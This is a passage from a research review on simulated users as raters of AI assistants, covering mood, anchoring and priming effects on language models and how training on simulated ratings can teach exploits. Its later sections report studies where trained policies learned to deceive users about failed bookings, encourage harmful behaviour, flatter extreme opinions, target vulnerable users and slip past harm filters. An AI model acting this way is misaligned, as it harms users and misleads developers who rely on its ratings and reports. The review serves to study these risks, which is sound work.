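The researchers took tasks from published studies of how incidental emotions affect people and rewrote them for a language model. The table summarises the main contrasts for Qwen3-4B.

| Emotion and task | Published finding in people | Emotion in the prompt | Steered activations |
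|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, choosing between a gamble and a sure payment | Fewer gambles | Almost no gambles | Fewer gambles, still sensitive to the stakes |
| Fear, gambles that can lose money | More weight on losses | Refused every gamble | More weight on losses |
| Sadness, known or unknown odds | Less avoidance of unknown odds | Slightly more avoidance | Less avoidance |
| Disgust, moral condemnation | Harsher, though researchers dispute this | Harsher | Harsher |
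| Anger or sadness, relying on stereotypes | More when angry, less when sad | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Sadness, sharing money with a stranger | More generous | More generous | More generous |
| Anger, help for people on welfare | Less help | No clear effect | More help |

Prompting often shifted answers in the same direction as in people, but much too far. In the gambling task, a prompt describing fear nearly eliminated gambling, even when the gamble was worth up to 15% more on average than the sure payment. Asking for only mild fear also nearly eliminated gambling, which is clearer evidence of overshooting, since a cautious person might also refuse those gambles. Steering had more gradual effects, which generally grew as the steering got stronger.

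The model's written reasoning suggests why. When the prompt included an emotion, the model worked out how a frightened or angry person would be expected to behave and then behaved that way. When the model was steered instead, its reasoning took on an emotional tone and included remarks about shaking. Tak and colleagues describe this as the difference between thinking about emotion and emotional thinking. A role-playing simulator whose persona includes a mood also gets the emotion through its prompt, so its ratings may reflect a common belief about how moods affect people, which can exaggerate the actual effect.

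Steering has its own problems. The anger direction may mix personal anger with moral outrage, which would explain why steering towards anger made the model more generous to people on welfare. Steering too strongly also makes the model lose track of the task. In one example, Qwen3-8B, steered towards fear, spent much of its reasoning trying to work out what the question was. The right strength differs between models, so a developer would have to calibrate it for each one.

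Neither method corrected the model's behavior on tasks where it already differed from people. People usually ask more to sell an object they own than they would pay to buy it. Qwen3 named lower selling prices than buying prices, and adding sadness or disgust did not reliably change this.

Tak and colleagues compared the direction of each effect with published findings instead of testing people. Some of those findings may be no more reliable than the early mood studies on life satisfaction. A model may also have learned a famous result from its training data. The researchers raise this possibility for a game in which sad people are more likely to reject unfair offers, which many psychology and economics texts describe. Matching a published finding is therefore weaker evidence than matching new data from people who did the same task.

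The mood effects were most stable in structured choices, such as gambles, and less stable when the model read a short case and gave an opinion on a five-point scale. Rating an assistant is more like giving an opinion, so the gambling results may not apply to it. The effects also varied between models, and turning off the model's written reasoning weakened or reversed some of them.

### Emotions from earlier text

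When a simulated user mentions something upsetting and later rates the assistant, the simulated user's mood comes from the earlier text. Several studies have placed emotional text before a question, but in most of them the question was only about the model's emotional state.

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues gave twelve early models a 21-item anxiety questionnaire. They kept the six whose answers stayed reasonably consistent when the options were reordered or the items reworded. Before each item, they added about 100 words in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 described either something that made it anxious or a neutral fact. All six models had higher anxiety scores after the anxious text than after the neutral text. Four also scored higher than they did with no text. The other two, GPT-3 and Falcon-40B-Instruct, already scored high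 without any text.

The questionnaire measures trait anxiety, a person's lasting tendency to worry. Reading one paragraph should not change this tendency much, although people's answers do vary a little with how they feel. The higher scores may therefore mean that the anxious text led the model to simulate a habitually anxious person, which would be user drift rather than a change of mood.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also later gave the models an unrelated set of deliberately ambiguous questions. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi on a phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using it. The right answer is that there isn't enough information, and the researchers counted choosing either person as biased.

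The odds of a biased answer were about 1.9 times as high after anxious text as with no text, and about 2.0 times as high after neutral text. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores also led to slightly more bias, so emotion may have had a small effect beyond that of adding text. An experiment on mood needs a neutral passage of similar length for comparison. If the researchers had compared anxious text only with an empty prompt, they could have attributed to anxiety an effect that almost any paragraph would have produced.

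*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) reports GPT-4's scores on a questionnaire about current feelings, with items such as "I am tense" and total scores from 20 to 80. GPT-4 scored 30.8 with no added text. After first-person accounts of traumatic events, such as a car accident or an ambush, it averaged 67.8, well into the range that counts as high anxiety in people. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, the average fell to 44.4. Neutral text raised the score less than the traumatic accounts did and, when it followed them, lowered it less than the relaxation exercises did.

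If ratings shifted as these scores did, an upsetting remark early in a conversation could still affect a simulated user's ratings after the assistant had offered some comfort. But the study measured only questionnaire scores, and the University of Zurich's announcement of it lists longer conversations among the open questions.

More recent models also report different moods after different texts. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, gave four small models news headlines and asked them to imagine that they could feel emotions. After each headline, the models described their mood on six scales, including happiness, anger, fear and confidence, by choosing options such as happy, neutral or unhappy. Without labels, false headlines produced mostly negative answers. When separate prompts labeled the same headlines as false, GPT-5.4 mini,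 Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave mostly positive answers. Claude's share of "confident" answers rose from 22% to 99.6%. The answers of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano changed less, and in mixed directions.

In a second experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues told the models to pretend to be people of different races, ages and genders. The models reacted more negatively as Black personas than as White ones in 82 of the 84 comparisons with a statistically significant difference, including for headlines unrelated to race. A simulated user's starting mood may therefore depend on the demographic details in its persona. A fair experiment on mood would use the same personas in every condition.

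None of these three studies measured a later rating of something unrelated to the emotional text. Coda-Forno and colleagues came closest, but their later task was a choice between three answers. Tak and colleagues collected unrelated ratings, but the emotions in their study came from the persona or the activations rather than from an earlier event in a conversation. A direct test would have a simulated user mention bad news, continue with an unrelated task and then rate the assistant's help with that task.

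### Reported mood and felt mood

A model's reported mood is its answer to a question about how it feels, and these experiments provide no evidence that the models experience moods. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" only as a metaphor for GPT-4's questionnaire answers, and AlDahoul and colleagues call the reactions they measured simulated affect. Activation steering changes a model's internal activations, but it shows only that a pattern associated with emotional text can change the model's output.

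According to the theory of mood as information, people's feelings influence both the mood they report and how they rate other things. Researchers can therefore ask about mood to check that a manipulation worked. In a model, the mood report and the rating are two outputs from similar prompts, and one can change without the other. GPT-4's anxiety score more than doubled after it was given a traumatic account, but that does not show how it would have rated a recipe.

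Reported mood can also reflect reading comprehension. If a model reads a first-person account of an ambush and is then asked whether it is tense, its answer may describe the narrator's state. For the same reason, a simulated user that has just described a bereavement will probably report sadness, whether or not that sadness affects its rating of tax advice.

Asking about mood can also influence the rating, because the question draws attention to the mood. A developer can avoid this by asking for the mood in one copy of the conversation and the rating in another.

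### The discounting test

A simulated user that lowers its ratings after bad news might only have learned that unhappy people give low ratings. A stricter test of human likeness is whether the effect shrinks when somebody points out the irrelevant cause of the mood, as the rainy-day effect did in the 1983 telephone experiment.

The test needs four groups of simulated users. Two groups have had a bad train journey and two an uneventful one, and all the users mention their journey before asking for help with something else. Just before the rating, the assistant remarks to one group of each pair that train journeys can affect people's mood. An invented example of the average ratings follows.

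| | Uneventful journey | Bad journey | Mood effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remark | 7.0 | 6.4 | −0.6 |
| Remark about the journey | 7.0 | 6.9 | −0.1 |

The remark reduces the mood effect by 0.5 points. The users with uneventful journeys are needed because the remark might change ratings regardless of mood, for example by making the assistant seem considerate.

None of the five experimental studies described above includes such a test. Tak and colleagues come closest to discussing one, noting that emotions affect people more strongly when the source isn't obvious, that their own prompts made the source explicit, and that future work should try less obvious methods. The headline study's design is only superficially similar. In that study, a label that discredits a headline changes the reported mood itself, whereas discounting leaves the mood unchanged.

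One example from Tak and colleagues suggests that a prompted mood may affect a model's answer even when its reasoning treats the mood as irrelevant. Qwen3-4B, told to act afraid, was asked whether it was morally better to save one life for certain or to take an action that would save either three or five. Its reasoning included repeated statements that the moral judgement should not depend on the fear. It still chose to save one life, because it had been told to pretend to be afraid. A single example is weak evidence, but it points to a general difficulty with role-playing simulators. People can ignore a mood they recognise as irrelevant, but a simulator that ignores its persona's mood may be disobeying its instructions.

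The discounting test could help explain why a simulated user's ratings fall after bad news. If the model treats mood as people are thought to, mentioning the cause should shrink the effect. If the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions, a remark about the train journey should increase the effect by making the journey more prominent. Experimenters should use a cause that does not appear in well-known studies, since a model could have learned from textbooks that mentioning the weather makes its effect disappear.

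Activation steering allows a version closer to the soundproof-room experiment, in which Schwarz and Clore gave students a false explanation for their mood. A researcher could steer a simulated user towards sadness and then tell it that the chat window's grey design makes people gloomy. If the simulated user discounted its mood, its rating would move back towards normal, even though the prompt had not mentioned sadness before that explanation.

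Discounting is a difference between two differences, so detecting it takes a large sample. Suppose a bad journey lowers ratings by 0.3 standard deviations and the remark removes the effect completely. An 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance threshold requires about 350 ratings in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in total. If the original effect is only 0.1 standard deviations, the total rises to about 12,500. Collecting that many ratings may be affordable with simulated users but would cost far more with people. Because the human evidence for discounting is weak, a simulated user that shows no discounting may still be behaving as most people would.

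## Priming, anchors and earlier ratings

A simulated user receives both a remark about a bad train journey and a low score from an earlier evaluation as text before the rating question. Priming and anchoring have different explanations in people, but in a language model both happen because earlier text changes the probabilities of the next word. Experiments show that earlier scores often shift models' ratings, though the size of the shift varies widely between models. For priming, the harder problem is knowing which human results to compare a model with, because some published effects disappeared when researchers repeated the experiments on more people.

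### How earlier text affects a model

The usual account of priming is that an idea somebody has just met is easier to recall for a while, and that the effect fades as other thoughts take over. In a language model, every word in the prompt can affect the probability of each rating without being recalled, whether or not it is relevant. Most words probably have very little effect, because training teaches a model which parts of a text help to predict the rest. But the effect of earlier words doesn't fade with time, and a developer can remove it completely by deleting them, which an experimenter can't do with a person's memory.

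Models may also react to the wording of earlier text more than to its meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small changes to 30 descriptions of behaviour that people had rated as moral or immoral. In one, somebody cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, where negative numbers mean immoral, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. But when breaking a wounded soldier's hand became taking his hand, the model's rating changed slightly more than people's. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, older model. A simulated user with the same weakness might lower its rating after mentioning that its phone had died, because the sentence resembles news of a death.

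### Scores left in the prompt

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier score affects a judge's rating. Eight models rated 20 texts (summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions) from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the criteria. Another also described the text as a revision. A third added an attempt number and an earlier score drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. The texts never changed, so a judge that considered only their quality would give the same average rating with all three prompts.

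The table compares the third prompt with the first.

| Model | Average shift in points | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 |

All the shifts except the last are statistically significant. Claude's ratings moved by the most points, but Llama 3.2 3B has the largest *d* because its ratings varied less. The shift averaged 0.05 points for code reviews and about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. Code usually has firmer quality standards than creative writing, so satisfaction ratings may be among the more easily shifted.

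#### The number and the framing

Kapetanovic and colleagues used the middle prompt to separate the effect of calling the text a revision from the effect of the earlier score. On one creative-writing task, chosen because it showed a strong effect, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. The revision label accounts for 0.20 points of the drop, and the additions in the third prompt account for the other 0.44. They warn against attributing all of the 0.44 to the score, because the third prompt also included an attempt number.

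On this task, earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 all had nearly the same effect on the rating. If the earlier score were acting as an anchor, a lower score should have pulled the rating down further. The model may have treated the presence of an earlier score as a hint that somebody had found fault with the text.

The value did matter on another task, a summary about relativity, where GPT-4.1's rating rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. A classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman gives a rough human comparison. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one, a rise of

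(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

per point. The two figures are similar, but the situations are not. A number from a wheel is obviously irrelevant, whereas the prompt presented the earlier score as a real evaluation, which a sensible human judge might also take into account.

#### Trying to ignore an anchor

Kapetanovic and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and notes about revisions. On the relativity summary, the total shift was −0.46 with this warning and −0.43 without it. The warning stopped the rating from depending on the value of the earlier score, but the rating still fell whenever the prompt included an earlier score. Asking the model to reason step by step made the shift larger, at −0.63.

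The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. An incorrect earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% whether or not the label was there.

A simulated user that fails to ignore an anchor can still resemble a person. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which anchoring persisted even when people knew about it, had relevant expertise or had an incentive to be accurate. By contrast, according to mood-as-information theory, people stop relying on a mood once they notice that something irrelevant caused it. If both accounts are right, a realistic simulated user should discount a mood more easily than an anchor.

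#### High and low scores

All the earlier scores in that study were below 4, so it could not show whether a high score raises ratings. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested both high and low ratings on three decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer. Their prompts claimed that an automated judge or previous readers had rated a text high or low. Ratings were higher after the favourable claim for every model and every kind of text, by 0.8% to 21.2% of the scale's range, equivalent to 0.03 to 0.85 points on a five-point scale.

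The model Perplexity Decider gave almost identical answers when the researchers repeated a request, yet it was often the most easily influenced. In one test, it chose the funnier of two texts after reading that 80% of readers preferred one of them. Switching the claim to the other text changed its choice in 40% of pairs, compared with 0.08% when the researchers repeated the same request. A developer who checked only whether a simulated user gave the same ratings when asked again would miss this problem.

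#### Comparisons with people

Neither of these studies tested people on the same prompts. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial comparison based on 50 computer-science papers with up to five reviews each. It uses regression to estimate how much each reviewer's score counted towards the decision to accept or reject a paper. The first reviewer's score had a weight of 0.255 in GPT-4o's decisions and 0.193 in those of human committees.

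This difference fits the idea that models anchor on whatever comes first, but 50 papers are too few to estimate five weights precisely. Committee members may also have read the reviews in a different order than the model did. A firmer test would shuffle the reviews so that the same review came first in some runs and last in others.

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, come closer to a direct comparison. In their experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and about half of them saw an AI-generated label next to each headline, ranging from "inaccurate" to "accurate". Three models then answered in the place of each participant, using a short persona and the same headlines and labels. The researchers measured the effect with partial eta squared (*η*²), roughly the share of the remaining variation in ratings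 that the labels explain. For two groups of about equal size, it converts approximately to

*d* ≈ 2√[*η*² / (1 − *η*²)].

| Source of ratings | *η*² | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.168 | 0.90 |

GPT-5.2 nearly matched people, while the small Llama model reacted about eight times as strongly. GPT-5.2 also came closest to people on individual headlines, where its rating shifts correlated with theirs at 0.86. The average effect probably understates the labels' influence, because some labels raised ratings and others lowered them. A label about accuracy is relevant to a rating of accuracy, so GPT-5.2's similarity to people here doesn't show that it would react like a person to an irrelevant number.

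### Rating things separately or together

A simulated user's own earlier ratings can also change its later ones. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. The models rated each amount in a separate prompt, one at a time with their earlier ratings in context, or all together in a single prompt. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 completed all three conditions, with 30 simulated participants in each.

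The researchers described the ratings with a curve,

strength of feeling = *β* × amount<sup>*ρ*</sup>.

If *ρ* is 1, twice the money produces twice the feeling, and if *ρ* is close to 0, the amount hardly affects the feeling. The third column below compares the feeling from a £12 win or loss with the feeling from a £1 win or loss, calculated from the curve.

| How the model rated the amounts | *ρ* | Feeling about £12, relative to £1 |
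|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.16–0.20 | 1.5–1.6 times as strong |
| In sequence, with earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 2.3–4.0 times |
| All together | 0.87–0.98 | 8.7–11.4 times |

A second experiment about rising and falling share prices showed the same progression. When a model is given one amount alone, it can rely only on a general association between winning and feeling good, so it rates a small win nearly as high as a large one. Earlier ratings give it something to compare the new amount with. People's judgements also become more sensitive to size when they can compare things side by side. But Marks and Vollberg tested no human participants, and the human value of about 0.88 that they cite comes from choices between gambles, so it doesn't show which condition is most realistic.

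Eight of the nine chat models that rated gains and losses separately generally rated gains as more intense than equal losses, whereas people in a similar task had rated them about equally intense. Gemini 3 Flash gave large wins the highest possible rating but placed large losses only about halfway to the bottom of the scale.

A simulated user that gives each rating in a separate prompt might therefore react to a slight delay almost as strongly as to a lost booking. Keeping earlier ratings in view could help it distinguish the two, but each rating would then depend on the previous ones. In the sequential condition, some simulated participants produced nearly straight lines and others produced curves close to a step, perhaps because their first few answers set a standard for the rest. These results come from only two models, which rated money without playing a user, so the size of the effect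 may differ for ratings of an assistant.

### Repeating psychology experiments on models

Larger collections of experiments show how often models reproduce many kinds of published effects. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management journals on three models. In every experiment, participants read a scenario and responded to it. The researchers collected as many answers from each model as the original study had participants.

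An effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the original direction. A main effect is the average effect of one factor, while an interaction means that one factor's effect depends on another factor.

| Model | Main effects reproduced | Interactions reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.6% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.2% | 62.9% |

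The gap between main effects and interactions is even wider in a separate set of media experiments. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports that simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). Interactions are also harder to replicate in people, partly because they require larger samples. The gap matters for simulated users because discounting is an interaction between mood and a mention of its cause.

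#### Effects that are too large

The models usually produced larger effects than people did. Cui and colleagues converted the effects to correlations and compared them on the Fisher *z* scale, which Cohen's *q* also uses. On that scale, the models' effects were about two to three times as large, so a correlation of 0.20 in people would correspond to roughly 0.38 to 0.54 in a model.

When the original study had found no significant main effect, the simulated responses produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. Some of these may be false positives, but a narrow spread of answers can also make a small real effect easier to detect. With 100 people per group, an experiment would detect an effect of *d* = 0.10 only about 11% of the time. If a model's narrower spread raised *d* to 0.25 for the same shift in points, the experiment would detect it about 42% of the time.

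*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) also reviews a comparison by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 preregistered survey experiments. Across the two collections of experiments, the correlations between the models' effects and people's were roughly 0.85 and 0.5, and models overestimated the size of effects in both. Models are therefore better at predicting which effects will be larger than how large they will be.

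These results are only indirect evidence about priming, because Cui and colleagues excluded experiments that used priming to change participants' motivation, emotions or thinking. They also rewrote the prompts for 35% of the studies, often to emphasise details that the model had overlooked. Studies with unaltered prompts had similar success rates, but emphasising a detail would undermine a priming experiment, which depends on people not noticing the prime's influence.

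### Matching the literature or matching people

A high replication rate shows that a model agrees with published results, but the rate can be too high. If some of those results are wrong, a model that reproduces them disagrees with people. Of the 14 text-based findings from Many Labs 2 discussed below, 9 (64%) held up in people. Claude reproduced 81% of the main effects in Cui and colleagues' collection. If only 64% of those effects are real, then at least 17 of every 100 effects in the collection are ones that Claude reproduced but people do not show. The true share for that collection is unknown.

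A model could reproduce a mistaken finding because its training data described it. Cui and colleagues consider this unlikely for their experiments, since GPT-4 could not give accurate information about the articles and was given only one experimental condition at a time. The risk is greater for famous priming experiments. The same error could also occur without such data, because researchers often test effects that seem intuitively plausible, and a model trained on human writing may predict the same effects. Changing the names and details in an experiment would not remove this second source of error.

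*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested the problem directly by running the 14 experiments on GPT-4o and three small open models. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from each model for each setup. Five of the original findings had failed to replicate in Many Labs 2, which found either no significant effect or an effect in the opposite direction. The table shows how the models did on these five at a temperature of 1. "Unusable" means the researchers had to discard the experiment, for example because the model refused to answer.

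| Published finding | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading about an orderly natural event makes people keener to pursue a goal | No effect | Reproduced | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A film star's kiss appeals more, compared with 50 dollars, when both are unlikely | Opposite | Reproduced | No effect | All answers identical | No effect |
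| People prone to disgust see encouragement of gay kissing as more intentional | No effect | Reproduced | Unusable | Unusable | Reproduced |
| Asking about a relationship first ties it more closely to life satisfaction | No effect | Opposite | Opposite | Opposite | Unusable |
| A parent with extreme traits is both awarded and denied custody more often | Opposite | No clear effect | Opposite | Opposite | Opposite |

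Most of these results count against the idea that models simply repeat the literature. The models reproduced failed findings in only 4 of 17 usable cases, compared with 14 of 29 cases for findings that had held up in people. They distinguished between the two groups to some extent but missed about half of the real effects. The low rate for failed findings could therefore partly reflect a tendency to produce few effects of any kind.

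The kiss and custody experiments are especially useful because people's answers went in the opposite direction from the published findings, so a model can't match both. Three of the four models matched people on custody. GPT-4o matched the literature on the kiss at all three temperatures tested. It also reproduced the most failed findings, three out of five. Perhaps it had learned more of the literature than the smaller models had, but the evidence for this is weak because at the two lower temperatures it reproduced only the kiss effect.

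Two of the 14 experiments resemble priming. One is the orderly-event study in the table, which had no significant effect on people. GPT-4o showed a barely significant effect at a temperature of 1, with a *d* of 0.10. In the other, people who read a passage describing them and others as "consumers" instead of "individuals" trusted others less to conserve water, a finding that replicated in Many Labs 2. GPT-4o reproduced it with a *d* of 6.53 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.59 at 0.5. Llama's *d* fell from 0.78 at the lowest temperature to a nonsignificant 0.01 at the highest. According to Saynova and colleagues, no effect in Many Labs 2 had a *d* above 2, even in the original studies. They attribute such inflated values to the narrow range of answers at low temperatures. A developer could therefore make this priming effect look very large or absent through the choice of model and temperature,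 using the same prompt.

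## How training turns a simulator's errors into learned behaviour

When a developer tests an assistant with a simulated user, an exaggerated mood effect makes the test results wrong. If the developer also trains the assistant on the simulated user's ratings, the error changes the assistant too. The size of that change depends on how much context affects the ratings, compared with how much good work does.

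### An invented example

The following model is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. An assistant divides its effort between doing the task well, which produces quality *q*, and creating a favourable context, which takes effort *c*. It might, for instance, cheer the user up just before the rating. The rating is

rating = *q* + *b* × *c*,

where *b* is the rater's sensitivity to context. The assistant can't do both fully, because

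*q*² + *c*² = 1.

Training pushes the policy towards the mix of *q* and *c* with the highest rating. This is the point where *c* / *q* = *b*, which gives

*q* = 1 / √(1 + *b*²) and a rating of √(1 + *b*²).

Suppose people have a sensitivity of 0.2. The table shows what a policy learns from people and from two simulated users, one that exaggerates the context effect and one that has none. Inflation is the human rating minus the quality, calculated before rounding.

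| Rater in training | *b* in training | Quality | Rating in training | Rating from people | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Exaggerating simulator | 0.8 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Simulator with no context effect | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A developer who trains an assistant on the exaggerating simulator sees a simulated rating of 1.28 and may think the assistant is excellent. People rate it 0.91, lower than they would rate an assistant trained on their own ratings, and its quality has fallen by about a fifth.

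The human rating of 0.91 is also more inflated than the 1.02 that people give an assistant trained on their own ratings. People are no more sensitive to cheering up than before, but the assistant now does about three times as much of it. Training on a simulator that overstates this sensitivity can therefore inflate human ratings more than training on people would, while still lowering quality. Even an exploit that people respond to only weakly can distort their ratings if the policy uses it constantly.

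The loss of quality grows faster than the sensitivity *b*. When *b* rises fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8, the lost quality rises elevenfold, from 0.02 to 0.22. In this model, context effects as small as those most large studies find in people would do little harm, and most of the danger comes from simulators that exaggerate them.

An assistant trained with a simulator that has no context effect won't learn to exploit one, but the simulator is a poor tool for finding such an exploit. If a developer tested the assistant with a quality of 0.78, the simulator would accurately rate it 0.78. The developer would not learn that people's ratings of the same assistant are inflated, or that cheering users up affects ratings at all.

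People may also react in the opposite direction from the simulator. A user might find the cheering manipulative, or compare a dull answer unfavourably with the pleasant chat before it, much as students in a pleasant room rated their own housing lower. If the human sensitivity is −0.2, the assistant trained on the exaggerating simulator gets

0.78 − 0.2 × 0.62 ≈ 0.66

from people, while its simulated rating is still 1.28.

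### Where the model fails

In the model, any effort spent on context reduces quality. But a compliment takes only a few words, so in practice an assistant might inflate its ratings with almost no loss of quality. In emotional support, cheering the user up may be part of the quality, in which case *q* and *c* can't be separated.

The rating also rises by the same amount with each compliment, without limit. Real scales have a maximum, and a tenth compliment probably adds less than the first. When simulated ratings are already near the maximum, an exploit can raise them only slightly, so the policy gets only a weak signal to learn it.

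Training may also never reach the best mix. An algorithm such as GRPO can reinforce only what the policy tries, so a policy that never cheers anyone up before a rating can't learn that doing so increases its reward. The model's figures are better read as the direction training pushes the policy than as a forecast of where it will end up.

Finally, the model assumes that people and simulators react equally strongly to quality. If a rater's reaction to quality has strength *a*, so that the rating is *aq* + *bc*, the best mix has *c* / *q* = *b* / *a*, which depends only on the ratio of the two sensitivities. A simulated user that reacts half as strongly as people to both quality and context would therefore teach the same behaviour as people do. One with the human sensitivity to context, 0.2, but only a quarter of the human sensitivity to quality would teach the same behaviour as the exaggerating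 simulator, since 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. A developer who measured only the size of the mood effect, in points or as *d*, would miss the weaker reaction to quality.

### Training on simulated users who are easy to exploit

The best-known demonstration that a policy can learn such exploits is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which predates most of today's simulators. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a simulated thumbs up or thumbs down. They used KTO, an algorithm that learns from individual replies labelled good or bad and so suits the feedback chat companies collect. After each round, the updated model held new conversations and received new feedback.

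The researchers built four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | Claim that the booking succeeded, or avoid the subject |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
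| Political questions | A user's question reveals a strong opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

In most settings the original model almost always behaved well, because its developers had trained it for safety. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Several Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

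The action-advice setting comes closest to a mood effect. Simulated users who tried the harmful activity had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the assistant's later replies more highly. The policy learned to bring about this experience to put users in a more generous mood. Williams and colleagues themselves call this setup unrealistic.

#### Two users in a hundred

The researchers also tested therapy conversations with a mixed population of simulated users, in which most rewarded honest advice and a few vulnerable users rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage them while still treating everyone else properly.

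The invented model shows why so few vulnerable users are enough. Suppose 2% of users have a sensitivity of 0.8 and the rest have none. The average sensitivity is 0.016, and a policy that can't tell the two groups apart keeps its quality above 0.999. If the policy can tell them apart, it gives the vulnerable users a quality of 0.78 and everyone else 1.00. The average quality is still 0.996, so a developer looking only at averages would hardly notice. Context effects that vary between people, like the individual reactions to weather that Yarkoni suggests, could allow the same kind of targeting if something in the conversation identifies the sensitive users.

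Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Scores on published tests of flattery and toxic language often barely changed after training, and they didn't change at all when 2% of users were vulnerable.

#### The limits of filtering

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This helped little in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the published tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.

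The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini check each conversation and remove those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed conversations scoring above 2. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the policy from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

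In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. A filter would probably do even worse against a mood exploit. A friendly question about the user's weekend looks harmless in any single conversation, and becomes suspicious only when the assistant asks it just before every rating.

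#### The weakness was in the instructions

The researchers designed some of the simulated users in these experiments to be vulnerable. They gave the model separate instructions for how vulnerable users and other users would give feedback, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote background stories implying that the vulnerable ones were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The targeting also worked when the stories didn't mention gullibility, as long as they differed in some way between the two groups, but the researchers had still built in the difference in feedback.

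The experiments therefore show that training can find a weakness and target the users who have it. They don't show how many people, or ordinary simulated users, have such a weakness. Williams and colleagues answer that their argument requires only a small minority of real users to reward bad behaviour. That is plausible for flattery but harder to claim for mood, where the average effect in people is small and nobody knows how much it varies.

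The conversations were also short, with only one or two replies from the assistant. Training with up to ten replies was unstable and did not increase harmful behaviour much further. A model would need stable training on longer conversations to learn the exploit of cheering the user up early and collecting the rating later.

### Weaknesses nobody wrote in

Later studies trained models on simulated audiences that weren't told to be gullible. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o-mini play 20 people with different life stories. Each person chose between two sales pitches, two campaign statements or two social media posts. El and Zou then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on whichever message most of the audience preferred. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's stated reasons.

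Another model checked the messages for five problems, including false claims about products and invented facts in posts about the news. Problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Several of the percentage increases make the change look larger than it is, because the problems were rare to begin with. False facts in Qwen's posts rose by 189% under one method, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. False claims in its sales pitches rose by 57%, from about 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches.

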